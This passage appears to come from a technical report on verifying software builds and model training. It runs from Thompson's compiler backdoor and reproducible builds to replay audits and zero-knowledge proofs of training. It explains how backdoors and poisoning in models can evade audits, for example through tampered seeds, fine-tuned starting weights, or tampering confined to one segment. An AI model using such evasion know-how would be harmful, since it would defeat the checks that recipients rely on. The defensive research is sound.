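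Karger and Schell pointed out that a trap door in the compiler could survive recompiling the whole system. Most of the core of Multics was written in the language PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. An attacker could alter the compiler to add a trap door whenever it compiled part of the core, and to add the alteration itself whenever it compiled the compiler. Karger and Schell thought this would cost perhaps five times as much as the break-ins they had carried out, which came to less than $4,000. They wrote that even several hundred times that amount would be nominal to a foreign agent.

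Thompson (1984), a co-creator of the Unix operating system, built such a compiler and explained it in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He began with the old programming puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material and copy that too.

He then showed that a compiler can contain information that is no longer in its source code. Suppose the programmers of a C compiler written in C want to add the code \v for the vertical tab character. The existing compiler rejects any source code that contains \v, so they first write the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source code, compile it and install the result. The new compiler accepts \v, so they can replace the 11 with \v. The source code no longer contains the number, but each compiler builds it into the next one it compiles.

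Thompson combined the two ideas by making two additions to the C compiler:

1. When the compiler translated the Unix login program, it inserted a flaw that made the program accept a password Thompson knew, as well as the user's own.
2. When the compiler translated its own source code, it inserted both additions.

Thompson compiled the altered source code once, installed the result, and deleted both additions from the source. After that, anyone could read the source code of the login program and the compiler without finding anything wrong, compile both, and still get a login program with a backdoor. He concluded that no amount of checking source code can make it safe to run programs from people one does not trust. He added that he could have used any program that handles other programs, or even the microcode inside a processor, where the flaw would be harder to find.

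Computer scientist David A. Wheeler recounts on his web page about *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that users of Thompson's compiler later noticed it grew by one byte each time they recompiled it. They experimented with it until the self-copying part broke, and Thompson is not sure they ever realized what it was. The extra byte was Thompson's mistake, which a careful attacker could easily avoid.

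### Diverse double-compiling

The obvious checks do not catch this attack. A user can compile the compiler's source code with the compiler itself and confirm that the result is identical to the original, but Thompson's compiler would pass this test because it copies itself. Switching to a second compiler only means trusting that one instead. Comparing the executables that two compilers produce from the same source code does not work either, because they normally differ even when neither compiler has a backdoor.

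Wheeler's answer, *diverse double-compiling*, develops an idea of Henry Spencer's. It starts with three things:

- A, the compiler executable that the user wants to check
- s, the source code that A is supposed to come from
- T, a second compiler that the user trusts for this one job

If c(s, X) is the executable that a compiler X produces from s, the user does two compilations and a comparison:

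B₁ = c(s, T)

B₂ = c(s, B₁)

Is B₂ identical to A, bit for bit?

The first compilation produces a compiler, B₁, whose bytes differ from those of A. But if A is honest, both are faithful translations of s, so they do the same thing, just as two honest compilers given a program for printing 2 + 2 will produce different executables that both print 4. B₁ and an honest A must therefore produce identical output when they compile s. B₁ outputs B₂. An honest A outputs another copy of A, if its makers built it by having it compile its own source code, which is common. So B₂ and A should be identical.

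If A contains Thompson's additions, B₂ does not match A, because T does not insert them into B₁ and B₁ therefore does not insert them into B₂. If the makers instead built A with an older compiler, the user compiles the older compiler's source code in the first step and A's source code in the second.

Wheeler proved formally that a match means A corresponds to s, under these main assumptions:

- Nothing in T, or in the machines and programs used for the test, changes the result. T can be slow, and can even be malicious in other ways.
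- T can compile the source code in step one and interprets it correctly.
- The compiler that T builds in step one always gives the same output for the same input. If it uses random numbers, the user must be able to fix the seed, as the widely used compiler GCC allows.

The user can choose T after the attack has taken place, so the attacker cannot know which compiler to corrupt. The user can also repeat the test with several compilers, and an attacker would then have to corrupt all of them.

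A match does not show that s is harmless. In 2016, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was inserting calls that collected usage data into the programs it compiled, and Wheeler notes that his test typically could not detect this. Somebody still has to read s, but that is ordinary work for programmers, while reading the executable of a large compiler is close to impossible. A mismatch does not prove an attack either, because one of the test's assumptions may have failed.

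Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler that he had deliberately corrupted. Other programmers have since used it on GNU Mes, a small C compiler meant as a starting point for building other software. They recompiled it on three versions of Linux with three different major versions of GCC and got identical results. Wheeler welcomes this work but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the checking compilers were closely related.

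### Reproducible builds

For programs other than compilers, a simpler check is for several parties to build the program from the same source code and compare the results. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) calls a build process reproducible if the same source code, supporting software and build tools always produce bit-for-bit identical files on any machine. Independent builders can then publish hashes of their results, and users can refuse any download whose hash does not match. If users accept the hash that more than half of the builders report, an attacker has to corrupt at least half of them. The method is aimed at attacks like the one on SolarWinds in 2020, in which intruders added malicious code to the company's Orion software during compilation.

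Builds often differ for trivial reasons even when nobody has tampered with them. Many tools write the date or the name of the current folder into the files they produce, or process files in an arbitrary order. In *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025) break down 422 known causes of mismatches. Dates and times accounted for 30 percent, randomness for 17 percent and folder names for 16 percent.

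Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions (complete operating systems assembled from thousands of packages), looks for these causes by building each package twice under different conditions. For example, the clock for the second build is set 18 months ahead. Debian also records the exact versions of the source code and everything else used in each build, along with hashes of the results. This record serves the same purpose as a training transcript, the record of a training run.

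By 2021, over 95 percent of the more than 30,000 packages in Debian's development branch were reproducible. In November 2023, the figure was 95.2 percent for Debian's release for ordinary PCs and 75.8 percent for Arch Linux, another distribution, according to Drexel and colleagues. No large distribution required packages to be reproducible at that time, but Debian now does. Packages that fail the check can no longer enter the branch that will become Debian 14 (Borisov, 2026, *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*). In May 2026, 23,371 of Debian's processor-independent packages passed and 414 failed, a success rate of about 98 percent (Sibaud, 2026, *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture*).

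These figures come largely from the people who make the distribution, but the security benefit depends on outsiders repeating the builds. Drexel and colleagues found few outsiders doing so, and set up their own server to check Arch Linux. The Reproducible Builds project (2026), which coordinates much of this work, now runs a service that tries to rebuild the packages Debian distributes. In June 2026 the project reported a demonstration of a Debian system that installs only reproducible packages.

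### When every builder shares a tool

Having many independent builders protects users less if they all use the same tools. Drexel and colleagues note that if every builder has the same corrupted compiler, their builds can contain malicious code and still be reproducible.

Malka, Sharma and colleagues attacked the Linux distribution NixOS in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026). A new Linux distribution needs some existing programs to build the first of its own. This starting set is called its *bootstrap seed* (unrelated to the seed of a random number generator), and in NixOS it has about twenty ready-made programs. The researchers tampered with one of these, a routine build tool that is not a compiler and never reads source code, and left all the source code and build instructions unchanged.

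They then built the distribution's graphical installer, which contains 1,199 packages. Every package built successfully, and no functional tests failed. Of the 3,791 programs a user can run from the command line, 3,790 carried the implant, which in this experiment only printed a message. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions skip the tool in question.

The attacker must be able to replace a program in the seed, and the result may not carry over directly to distributions that build their software differently. Malka and colleagues also made their implant easy to spot, whereas a real attacker could keep one dormant for years.

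Neither of the defenses above would have caught it. Diverse double-compiling changes only the compiler, so the corrupted tool would affect both sides of the comparison equally. A builder who starts from the same seed would reproduce the implant bit for bit. Wheeler's proof still holds, because it assumes that nothing in the test environment alters the result, and the corrupted tool violates that assumption.

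#### Starting from almost nothing

The direct remedy is to shrink the seed until people can check all of it. GNU Guix, another distribution, now starts from a seed of a few hundred bytes, which a patient reader can check by hand, unlike a whole compiler. It uses the seed to build a very simple tool, uses that to build a slightly better one, and continues until it has a full modern compiler. Everything above the seed comes from source code that people can read.

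This still requires trusting the processor. Wheeler's test could in principle apply to chips, but it needs a way to establish that two chips are identical, which is much harder than comparing two files. Chip designers also often lack the legal right to see the full design of the parts they buy.

### From programs to models

Training a model resembles compiling a program. A machine turns inputs that people can examine, at least in principle, into a long list of numbers that nobody can read.

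| Software | Model | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training program, data, settings and random numbers | Large collections of data are too long to read |
| Compiler and other build tools | Training software and hardware | Different machines round numbers differently |
| Executable | Weights | Weights that differ slightly can be equally good |
| Rebuilding | Retraining from the same ingredients | Retraining a large model is very expensive |
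| Compiling with a second compiler | Retraining with different random numbers | The results never become identical |

#### Rebuilding the weights

Bit-identical retraining is possible, but rounding makes it difficult. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers at once, in an order that can vary from run to run. Each training step starts from the results of the previous one, so tiny differences can grow into visibly different weights. Engineers can fix the order, but this usually slows training.

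The larger obstacle is cost. Drexel and colleagues checked Arch Linux on a refurbished PC with 16 gigabytes of memory, though building the largest packages takes at least 32. Many volunteers can afford such hardware. Repeating the training run of a leading language model takes about as much computing as the original run, and hardly any recipient could pay for it. By contrast, the bank in the loan example could probably retrain a small loan classifier on an ordinary computer.

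An auditor could save effort by accepting weights that nearly match. In software, a single changed bit can make a safe program unsafe, so builders require an exact match. Small differences in weights are usually harmless, but the auditor has to decide how much difference to allow, and a dishonest trainer can try to hide a backdoor within that limit.

#### What a match would establish

If the bank retrains the classifier with Snoogle's training program, data and random numbers and gets exactly the weights that Snoogle delivered, then Snoogle did not change the weights after training. The match also rules out the signature backdoor, provided someone has read the program and found no signature check in it.

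The backdoor in the cosine network comes from tampered random numbers, so a match does not rule it out. The bank would use the same numbers and reproduce the backdoor bit for bit, just as a builder with the same seed would reproduce the implant in NixOS.

Software engineers avoid this problem by removing randomness from the result or fixing the seed. That is safe for a compiler because its random choices should not affect what the finished program does. In training, however, the random numbers help determine the resulting model.

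#### Why compiling twice has no equivalent

If the bank retrained the model with its own random numbers instead of Snoogle's, it would get different weights even if Snoogle were honest, so a mismatch would not be evidence of a backdoor.

Diverse double-compiling solves the corresponding problem with its second step. A compiler's output can itself be a compiler, so the user can use it to compile the same source code again, which removes the differences that T introduced. A loan classifier outputs approvals and denials, not other classifiers, so retraining it has no second step after which the two versions should be identical.

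The bank cannot tell whether a classifier has been backdoored by comparing the behavior of the two classifiers. Two honestly trained classifiers will disagree about some borderline applicants if their training used different random numbers, and a backdoored classifier can behave like an honestly trained one on every application that the bank is able to find.

Checking the training system is more promising. An auditor could repeat the run with the same data and random numbers but with software and processors from different makers. If all of them follow the same rules for rounding and the order of operations, the weights should match exactly, and a mismatch could point to a corrupted tool. The programs that run the training are also ordinary software, so diverse double-compiling and reproducible builds apply to them directly.

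#### Starting weights

Models trained from scratch have one advantage over Linux distributions, which are built starting from a collection of ready-made programs that must be trusted. A model instead starts from random weights, which a program can generate from a seed of a few bytes.

Fine-tuning gives up this advantage. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model starts from a very large file it cannot read, like someone who builds software with another person's compiler. Even if the company documented its own work perfectly and others reproduced that work exactly, a backdoor in the downloaded model could pass through unnoticed. Something closer to Thompson's self-copying compiler could arise where companies use AI models to write the code that trains later models.

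#### Source code that nobody can read

In software, a matching build is useful because somebody can then read the source code. The training data for a large language model can exceed a trillion words, which would take one person about 33,000 years to read at 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year. Automated filters can search all of it, but only for things somebody thought to look for.

Reading the training data would also reveal less than reading a program does. The rules of a programming language define what each line does, so a skilled reader can work out its effect. Nobody can tell from a sentence of training text how it will change the finished model's behavior, and a harmful set of examples might contain none that looks suspicious on its own.

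Even in software, attackers exploit the parts that reviewers do not read. Malka and colleagues cite the 2024 backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool. The backdoor's author hid the malicious part in supporting files instead of the reviewable source code. People have checked almost none of a language model's training data.

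## Checking a training run by replaying parts of it

Repeating a whole training run takes about as much computation as the original. An auditor can avoid most of that computation by repeating only parts of the run, if the trainer has saved enough information for the auditor to start partway through.

### The training transcript

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls this saved information the training transcript and divides it into three parts:

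- the settings, the random seed and the loss function, which together set up the run
- the training data, in the order in which the model processed them
- a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training

Most training methods also keep running averages of past updates, called the optimizer state. A checkpoint has to include these, or the auditor can't resume training from it correctly.

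Shavit's paper is about how governments could check whether companies or other countries are following agreed rules on training large models. A bank that distrusts Snoogle could ask for the same training record.

Shavit gives four reasons why an auditor can't simply repeat the whole run. Two are the cost and the rounding differences described earlier. The trainer may also refuse to reveal its data, weights and settings. Finally, the trainer might submit a false transcript that ends in the right weights. In the crudest version, the trainer claims that the finished weights were the random starting point and that no training had happened yet.

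Shavit proposes that the trainer protect its secrets by first handing over only hashes of the transcript. The trainer later loads the files themselves onto a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The two sides check the files against the hashes and replay parts of the run there, and the auditor learns whether the checks succeeded without taking the data away.

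### Replaying with a tolerance

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, had already worked out a way to replay parts of a run. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and records which examples it used at each step. The auditor loads the checkpoint from step t, runs the next k steps on the recorded examples, and compares the result, W′, with the trainer's next checkpoint, W. The segment passes if

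d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance that the auditor sets in advance. The auditor replays the segments in which the weights moved furthest, because Jia and colleagues expected forged transcripts to contain unusually large jumps. A statistical test also checks that the starting weights look random. In their experiments, it could tell a small image network from a fresh one after about seven training steps.

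If the trainer started from an existing model, it must also supply a transcript for that model, and so on back to a model with randomly initialized weights. Very few publishers of downloadable models could do this today.

Rounding makes the tolerance necessary. Jia and colleagues trained an image classifier for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same starting weights and data order. They measured the error as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. Replaying single steps, each from its own checkpoint, gave an error of about 0.001. Replaying the whole run from the start gave 0.955, so the repeated model was almost as far from the original as an independently trained one. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced this to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

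Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to settle disputes over ownership. They argued that a thief with a stolen model would need at least as much computing to fake its transcript as the owner had used to train it. That turned out to be wrong. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), whose team included all seven original researchers, showed that forged transcripts could pass the check under a range of settings and with far less computing than earlier forgeries.

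Fang and colleagues traced the problem partly to the tolerance. It has to be loose enough to accept the rounding differences that arise in honest training, which leaves room for a forger to introduce deliberate ones. Nobody understands these differences well enough to set the tolerance optimally. Checking only the largest updates also lets a forger influence which updates the auditor checks. They concluded that nobody can make the method provably robust without a better understanding of how deep learning works.

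Snoogle is in a stronger position than a thief because it trained the classifier itself, so it has a genuine transcript and needs to falsify only the part it wants to hide. It may also be willing to spend more than the original training cost.

### Looking for traces of the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a cheaper test that doesn't repeat any training. A language model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it, and the advantage then gradually fades. For a text d and weights W, Choi and colleagues define

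memorization(d, W) = (average loss on held-out texts) − (loss on d)

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and held-out texts are ones the trainer kept out of training. If the average loss on held-out texts is 3.5 and the loss on d is 3.3, memorization is 0.2. The auditor compares this number at neighboring checkpoints. If the transcript puts d in segment 7, memorization of d should jump between the checkpoints before and after segment 7.

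Choi and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text and saved 18 checkpoints. On average, memorization of each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. The same pattern appeared in open models with up to a billion parameters and was clearer in larger models. The pattern was weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

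The test exposes made-up checkpoints because they lack the jump in memorization. It also limits how much of the declared data the trainer could have skipped. Suppose the auditor finds the change in memorization that a tenth of held-out texts fall below during a segment. Texts that the model trained on should rarely fall below it, but texts that the trainer secretly skipped behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them will. If 2 percent of the segment's declared texts fall below it, the trainer skipped at most about 20 percent of the declared texts, since 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2.

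With a 1 percent sample of the data, these tests take about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training. Choi and colleagues also make the trainer derive its random seed from a hash of the data, which leaves the trainer less freedom to pick a convenient seed.

The bank worries about the opposite kind of cheating, in which Snoogle trains on extra data that it leaves out of the transcript. The auditor can't measure memorization of texts it has never seen. When Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code amounting to 5 percent of one segment's data, the memorization test didn't detect it. The weights did move unusually far in that segment, and replaying it revealed the mismatch. A smaller addition, confined to a few segments, would escape both checks. Choi and colleagues say that their method therefore can't detect inserted backdoors, and that it also misses small direct changes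 to the weights, which are another way to insert one.

### Getting identical results on different machines

If replays of honest training always matched the original bit for bit, the auditor could set the tolerance to zero. A forger could then no longer pass off changes as normal variation between runs, and a single mismatched bit would be evidence of forgery.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) could get identical weights by repeating a run on the same type of graphics processor (GPU) with the right software settings. The weights diverged on a different type because GPUs differ in the number and size of their computing units and in the speed of their memory, so they split up the same calculation differently and add the numbers in a different order.

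To deal with differences between machines, Srivastava and colleagues calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after each layer. Rounding removes nearly all the differences, except when a number is close to a rounding boundary. For example, if both parties round to whole numbers and the trainer's machine gets 2.4999 where the auditor's gets 2.5001, the trainer rounds to 2 and the auditor to 3. The trainer therefore records in a log that this number was rounded down, and the auditor follows the log and also gets 2.

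The auditor can't follow the trainer's direction every time. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, the auditor might get 1.9999, and rounding that down would give 1. So the trainer records a direction only for numbers near a boundary and marks all the others "ignore".

Srivastava and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with 23 million parameters and on GPT-2, using three types of GPU. The final weights were identical for every pairing of trainer and auditor. Training took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

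The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 numbers per step. But the trainer can't predict which ones, so it has to log an entry for every number it rounds. For the image classifier, the compressed log took about 96 megabytes per step, or roughly 7.5 terabytes for the run of about 78,000 steps.

The log also gives a dishonest trainer a little influence, because the auditor copies some of its rounding decisions. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor. The trainer would still have to use the right program and data, and the models it could produce this way would differ less than models trained on the same data in different orders. They don't prove this, and they leave a full analysis to future work.

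In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) describe a method that does not use the log. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company that aims to combine many untrusted GPUs into a network for machine learning. Their software library, RepOps, makes all supported hardware add numbers in the same order. Training a language model with about 1 billion parameters took roughly 1.6 times as long with RepOps as without it.

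Later projects have made exact replay more practical. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run designed for auditing. The random seed and the list of source files determine the same stream of data regardless of the number of machines, so an auditor with a single device can replay a step that the original run spread across a cluster. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies exact replay to fine-tuning. All 2,100 tested steps, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, matched bit for bit, and the models' accuracy stayed within 0.011 percentage points of their accuracy with ordinary arithmetic. Each run lasted only 300 steps, and the leading language models are much larger.

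### Finding the step where two parties disagree

With exact replay, two parties can compare complete training runs by comparing one hash from each. If the hashes differ, each party can accuse the other of cheating, and a judge doesn't have the resources to train the model a third time to settle the dispute.

Srivastava and colleagues resolve this with a method from blockchain research. The trainer hashes its checkpoints and arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, and an auditor who repeats the run does the same. If the roots match, the auditor accepts the model. If they differ, the two parties compare the hashes one level down to see which half of the run contains the first disagreement, then repeat the process within that half. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten rounds are enough to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. The judge replays only the training between that checkpoint and the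 one before it.

This also protects Snoogle from false accusations, since an auditor who lied about the result would lose when the judge replayed that stretch. If Snoogle refuses to reveal a hash within the time allowed, it fails the audit. The bank can hire several auditors, and one honest auditor is enough to expose any cheating.

In Verde, the client gives the same job to two or more providers from the start and acts as referee if their results differ. The providers find the training step where they diverged by rerunning part of the training and saving checkpoints at closer intervals. This adds less than 6 percent to their work if they save 20 checkpoints at each stage. They then find the first operation within that step on which they disagree, and the client recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

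If at least one provider is honest, the client ends up with the correct weights. The client pays for at least two runs. For the 1-billion-parameter model, each run costs about 1.6 times as much as usual, so two cost about 3.2 times as much as one ordinary run. The protection fails if all the providers cheat in the same way, because their results agree and no dispute arises. Honest providers that unknowingly use the same tampered software would also agree.

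### How many segments to replay

A recipient that can't pay for a second full run can replay a random sample. Suppose Snoogle's run has 1,000 segments and an auditor replays 20 of them. If Snoogle cheated in b segments, the chance that the auditor misses all of them is about

(1 − b/1000)²⁰

With 100 bad segments, the chance that the auditor misses them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so the auditor catches Snoogle about 88 percent of the time. With one bad segment, the auditor catches Snoogle 2 percent of the time. The table shows the chance of finding at least one bad segment.

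| Bad segments out of 1,000 | 20 replays | 100 replays | 500 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These odds apply only if Snoogle commits to all its checkpoints before it learns which segments the auditor will choose. *ReplayAudit* makes the selection using a public randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes unpredictable numbers. In one demonstration, a dishonest trainer fabricated one unit of a 20-unit run. That unit happened to be among the three selected, and the audit rejected the run. A random draw of three units would include the fabricated one only 15 percent of the time.

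#### Why a backdoor is the hard case

Sampling works well against a trainer that cheats to save money. To cut its computing bill by 10 percent, Snoogle would have to fake about 100 of the 1,000 segments, and an auditor would probably notice.

Planting a backdoor can take much less cheating. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, cite research showing that the number of examples needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant as training runs get longer, so the poisoned share of the data shrinks. If Snoogle can fit its tampering into one segment, the auditor has to replay 900 of the 1,000 segments for a 90 percent chance of finding it. A 2 percent chance of being caught might still deter a company with a valuable reputation, but probably not one that expects to earn a lot from the backdoor.

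An auditor can improve the odds by also replaying segments that look unusual, such as those where the weights changed a lot. This helps against careless trainers, but the smaller the change a backdoor needs, the harder it is to notice.

Some backdoors leave no bad segment. If Snoogle chose the random numbers dishonestly, as in the cosine-network backdoor, or included poisoned loan records in the data it declared, the transcript is still accurate and all 1,000 replays succeed.

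### Recording every step

Liu and Sharma try to make the trainer account for every step without making anyone else repeat the run. Their software runs alongside the training program and does the following:

1. At every step, it records hashes of the data and the optimizer state, along with a *sketch* of the weights. To make the sketch, it multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random numbers, which gives a much shorter list, and hashes that list.
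2. Once it has recorded a step, it makes a random draw to decide whether to repeat the step. It repeats about 1 percent of them and compares the results with the record.
3. It signs each record and links it to the one before, so nobody can remove or reorder records later.

The recipient gets the chain of records, which it can check without a GPU, and confirms that the delivered weights match a sketch in the chain. Changing the weights after training normally breaks this match. Someone could choose a change that leaves the sketch the same, but it would have to alter more than a few weights. If the sketch reduces a row of weights to 50 numbers, such a change has to alter at least 51 weights in that row. Liu and Sharma tried to find such changes in a model with 100 million parameters, and the sketch still detected every change that meaningfully affected the model's output.

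Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest model, which they split across two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. They report that the system performs best in split runs like this one, because it can copy data while the GPUs are communicating. The system detected nearly all attempts to add, remove or swap training data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. But these attempts were spread evenly over the run, which makes them easier to catch by random sampling.

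The proven guarantee gets stronger with the number of bad steps. If a bad step also changes the optimizer state, it has at most a 99 percent chance of going undetected, so a run with 100 such steps has at most about a 37 percent chance of passing, and a run with 500 has at most about a 0.7 percent chance. The guarantee is weaker for a step that leaves both the sketch and the optimizer state correct, because the software then compares only one randomly chosen weight when it repeats the step.

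#### The program on the trainer's machine

The signatures come from a small program that Liu and Sharma call the attestor. It runs on the trainer's own computer, so the trainer controls everything around it. The program's code is scrambled to make it hard to understand. The method assumes that the trainer can't alter the program, copy it or imitate its behavior. If Snoogle could do any of these, it could sign any records it liked.

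Liu and Sharma gave an AI coding agent the software and eight hours to produce a convincing false record, and the agent failed. They did not commission a professional security audit, and the agent's failure is weak evidence about what a determined company could do in six months. The design also allows a cryptographic proof in place of the scrambled program, but that would be slower.

The method has two other gaps that matter for backdoors. It doesn't cover the starting weights, so a model fine-tuned from a backdoored one can have a valid record. The recipient may also see only a hash of the training program, in which case the record shows that the trainer used the same program at every step, but not what the program does.

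These choices make more sense for the problem Liu and Sharma set out to solve, which is that readers of research papers often can't tell whether a model's training data included the test questions. Liu and Sharma also run a public leaderboard where researchers can submit certified training runs.

### What a complete replay would settle

Each segment starts from a checkpoint that the trainer has already committed to, so different parties can replay different segments at the same time. Fifty auditors could cover a 1,000-segment run by taking 20 segments each. If every replayed segment matches exactly, and the declared seed produces the first checkpoint, then the declared program, data and random numbers produce the delivered weights.

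This would be as good for the bank as retraining the classifier and getting an exact match, which rules out undeclared data and later changes to the weights. A mismatch would show which segment was at fault, and a court could have an expert replay only that segment. Testing the finished classifier could not provide this kind of evidence.

The total computation is still at least that of the original run, and the trainer must store all the checkpoints. For a model with 8 billion parameters in 32-bit precision, the weights take up 32 gigabytes and the optimizer state another 64, so 1,000 checkpoints would need about 96 terabytes. The trainer could save fewer checkpoints, but then each auditor would have to replay a longer segment.

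Dividing the work so that each segment has only one auditor also means that the bank has to trust every auditor, because a dishonest one might approve the bad segment. If several auditors each repeat the whole run, only one of them has to be honest. Srivastava and colleagues also point out that a trainer that fine-tunes a closed model will accept only auditors it is willing to show the weights to. Snoogle could then have a say in who checks its work.

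## Cryptographic proofs and attested hardware

Replaying a training run takes about as much computation as the original run, and whoever replays it has to see the data and the weights. Snoogle could instead give the bank a cryptographic proof that takes seconds to check, or train the classifier inside a protected processor that signs a report of what it ran.

### What a proof of training states

A zero-knowledge proof of training shows that the committed weights result from running a stated procedure with stated settings on the committed data. Snoogle publishes the proof and commitments to its data, starting weights and final weights. The bank checks the proof against the commitments and confirms that the delivered weights match the commitment to the final weights. It learns nothing else about the data. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues,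 2025) distinguishes proofs of training from proofs of testing, which certify a reported score, and proofs of inference, which certify a single answer.

Training repeats one kind of step many times, so the proof has to cover every step. With the simplest training method, step t must satisfy

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η ∇ℓ(Wₜ, Bₜ), where every example in Bₜ is in the committed data

Here Wₜ is the list of weights before the step, Bₜ is the batch of examples, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss and η is a setting that controls the size of the change. The trainer proves three things about each step:

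- **Forward pass:** running the batch through the network, from the first layer to the last, gives the stated outputs and loss.
- **Backward pass:** working back from the last layer to the first gives the stated gradients.
- **Update:** combining the old weights with the gradients gives the stated new weights.

The weights at the end of one step must have the same commitment as the weights at the start of the next. Otherwise Snoogle could run and prove each step honestly but change the weights in between.

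### Proving one step

Most of the arithmetic in a network is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a matrix product is a long sum. The *sumcheck protocol* lets a trainer prove the value of a sum without the recipient having to add it up. Suppose Snoogle has committed to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and claims that they add up to 10. The formula f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

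1. Snoogle sends the sum f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) as a formula in x, which is 3 + 4x. The bank checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 7, add up to 10.
2. The bank picks a random x, say 5. The formula gives 23, so Snoogle must now show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) is 23. It sends f(5, y) = 11 + y, and the bank checks that 11 + 12 = 23.
3. The bank picks a random y, say 7. The formula gives 18, and Snoogle uses its commitment to show that f(5, 7) really is 18.

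If Snoogle had claimed a total of 11, it would have had to send a different formula in the first round, such as 3 + 5x. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so a random x almost certainly leaves Snoogle with another false claim, about a shorter sum. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) picks the random values from about 2²⁵⁴ possibilities. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. By the end, the false claim is about a single number, and checking that number against the commitment exposes it. In practice, a hash of the messages so far replaces the bank's random choices, so Snoogle can produce the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later.

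Functions such as ReLU are awkward to write as sums, so the trainer uses a public table of every valid input-output pair and proves that each pair it used appears in the table. These lookups can be the slowest part of proving. They took 97 percent of the proving time in the smallest ReLU network for which Zhong and colleagues proved robustness bounds.

The trainer also has to commit to the intermediate values of the calculation, which take up far more space than the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The proving work fits on one 80-gigabyte processor only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

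#### Folding the steps into one proof

If the trainer proved each step separately, a run of 10,000 steps would leave the bank with 10,000 proofs to check. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a system called Kaizen. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a trainer can prove that it did the check correctly. After step 2, the trainer proves that step 2 is correct and that a valid proof exists for step 1. After step 3, it proves that step 3 is correct and that a valid proof exists for steps 1 and 2. The latest proof covers the whole run so far and stays the same size however long the run is.

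### What the proofs cost

Kaizen's proofs are only 1.63 megabytes and take 0.13 seconds to check, but they are slow to produce. For an image network with about 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images, Kaizen needs 882 seconds per training step, according to a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take about 102 days and process only 160,000 images. An early version needed 22 minutes per step, so the method has improved, but this network is tiny by current standards.

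Proving how a model was trained is more practical for small models. Liang and colleagues also reran an older system that proves the training of a logistic regression with about 1,000 parameters. The system took 3,690 seconds to commit and 600 seconds to prove. If the bank's loan classifier were that simple, Snoogle could prove its training in an afternoon. But the bank could also retrain such a model itself, so the proof would mainly help if Snoogle refused to show its data.

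#### Fine-tuning only

Recent work on language models covers LoRA, a kind of training that takes less computation, leaving the original weights fixed and training a few small added matrices. Liao and colleagues prove the forward pass, the backward pass and the update for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. A step on a single training example took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, and committing to the values took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than 4 seconds. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at about 1,000 times that of the step itself. At one example per step, proving a run on 10,000 examples would take 14 to 29 days, not counting the commitments, though several machines could share the work.

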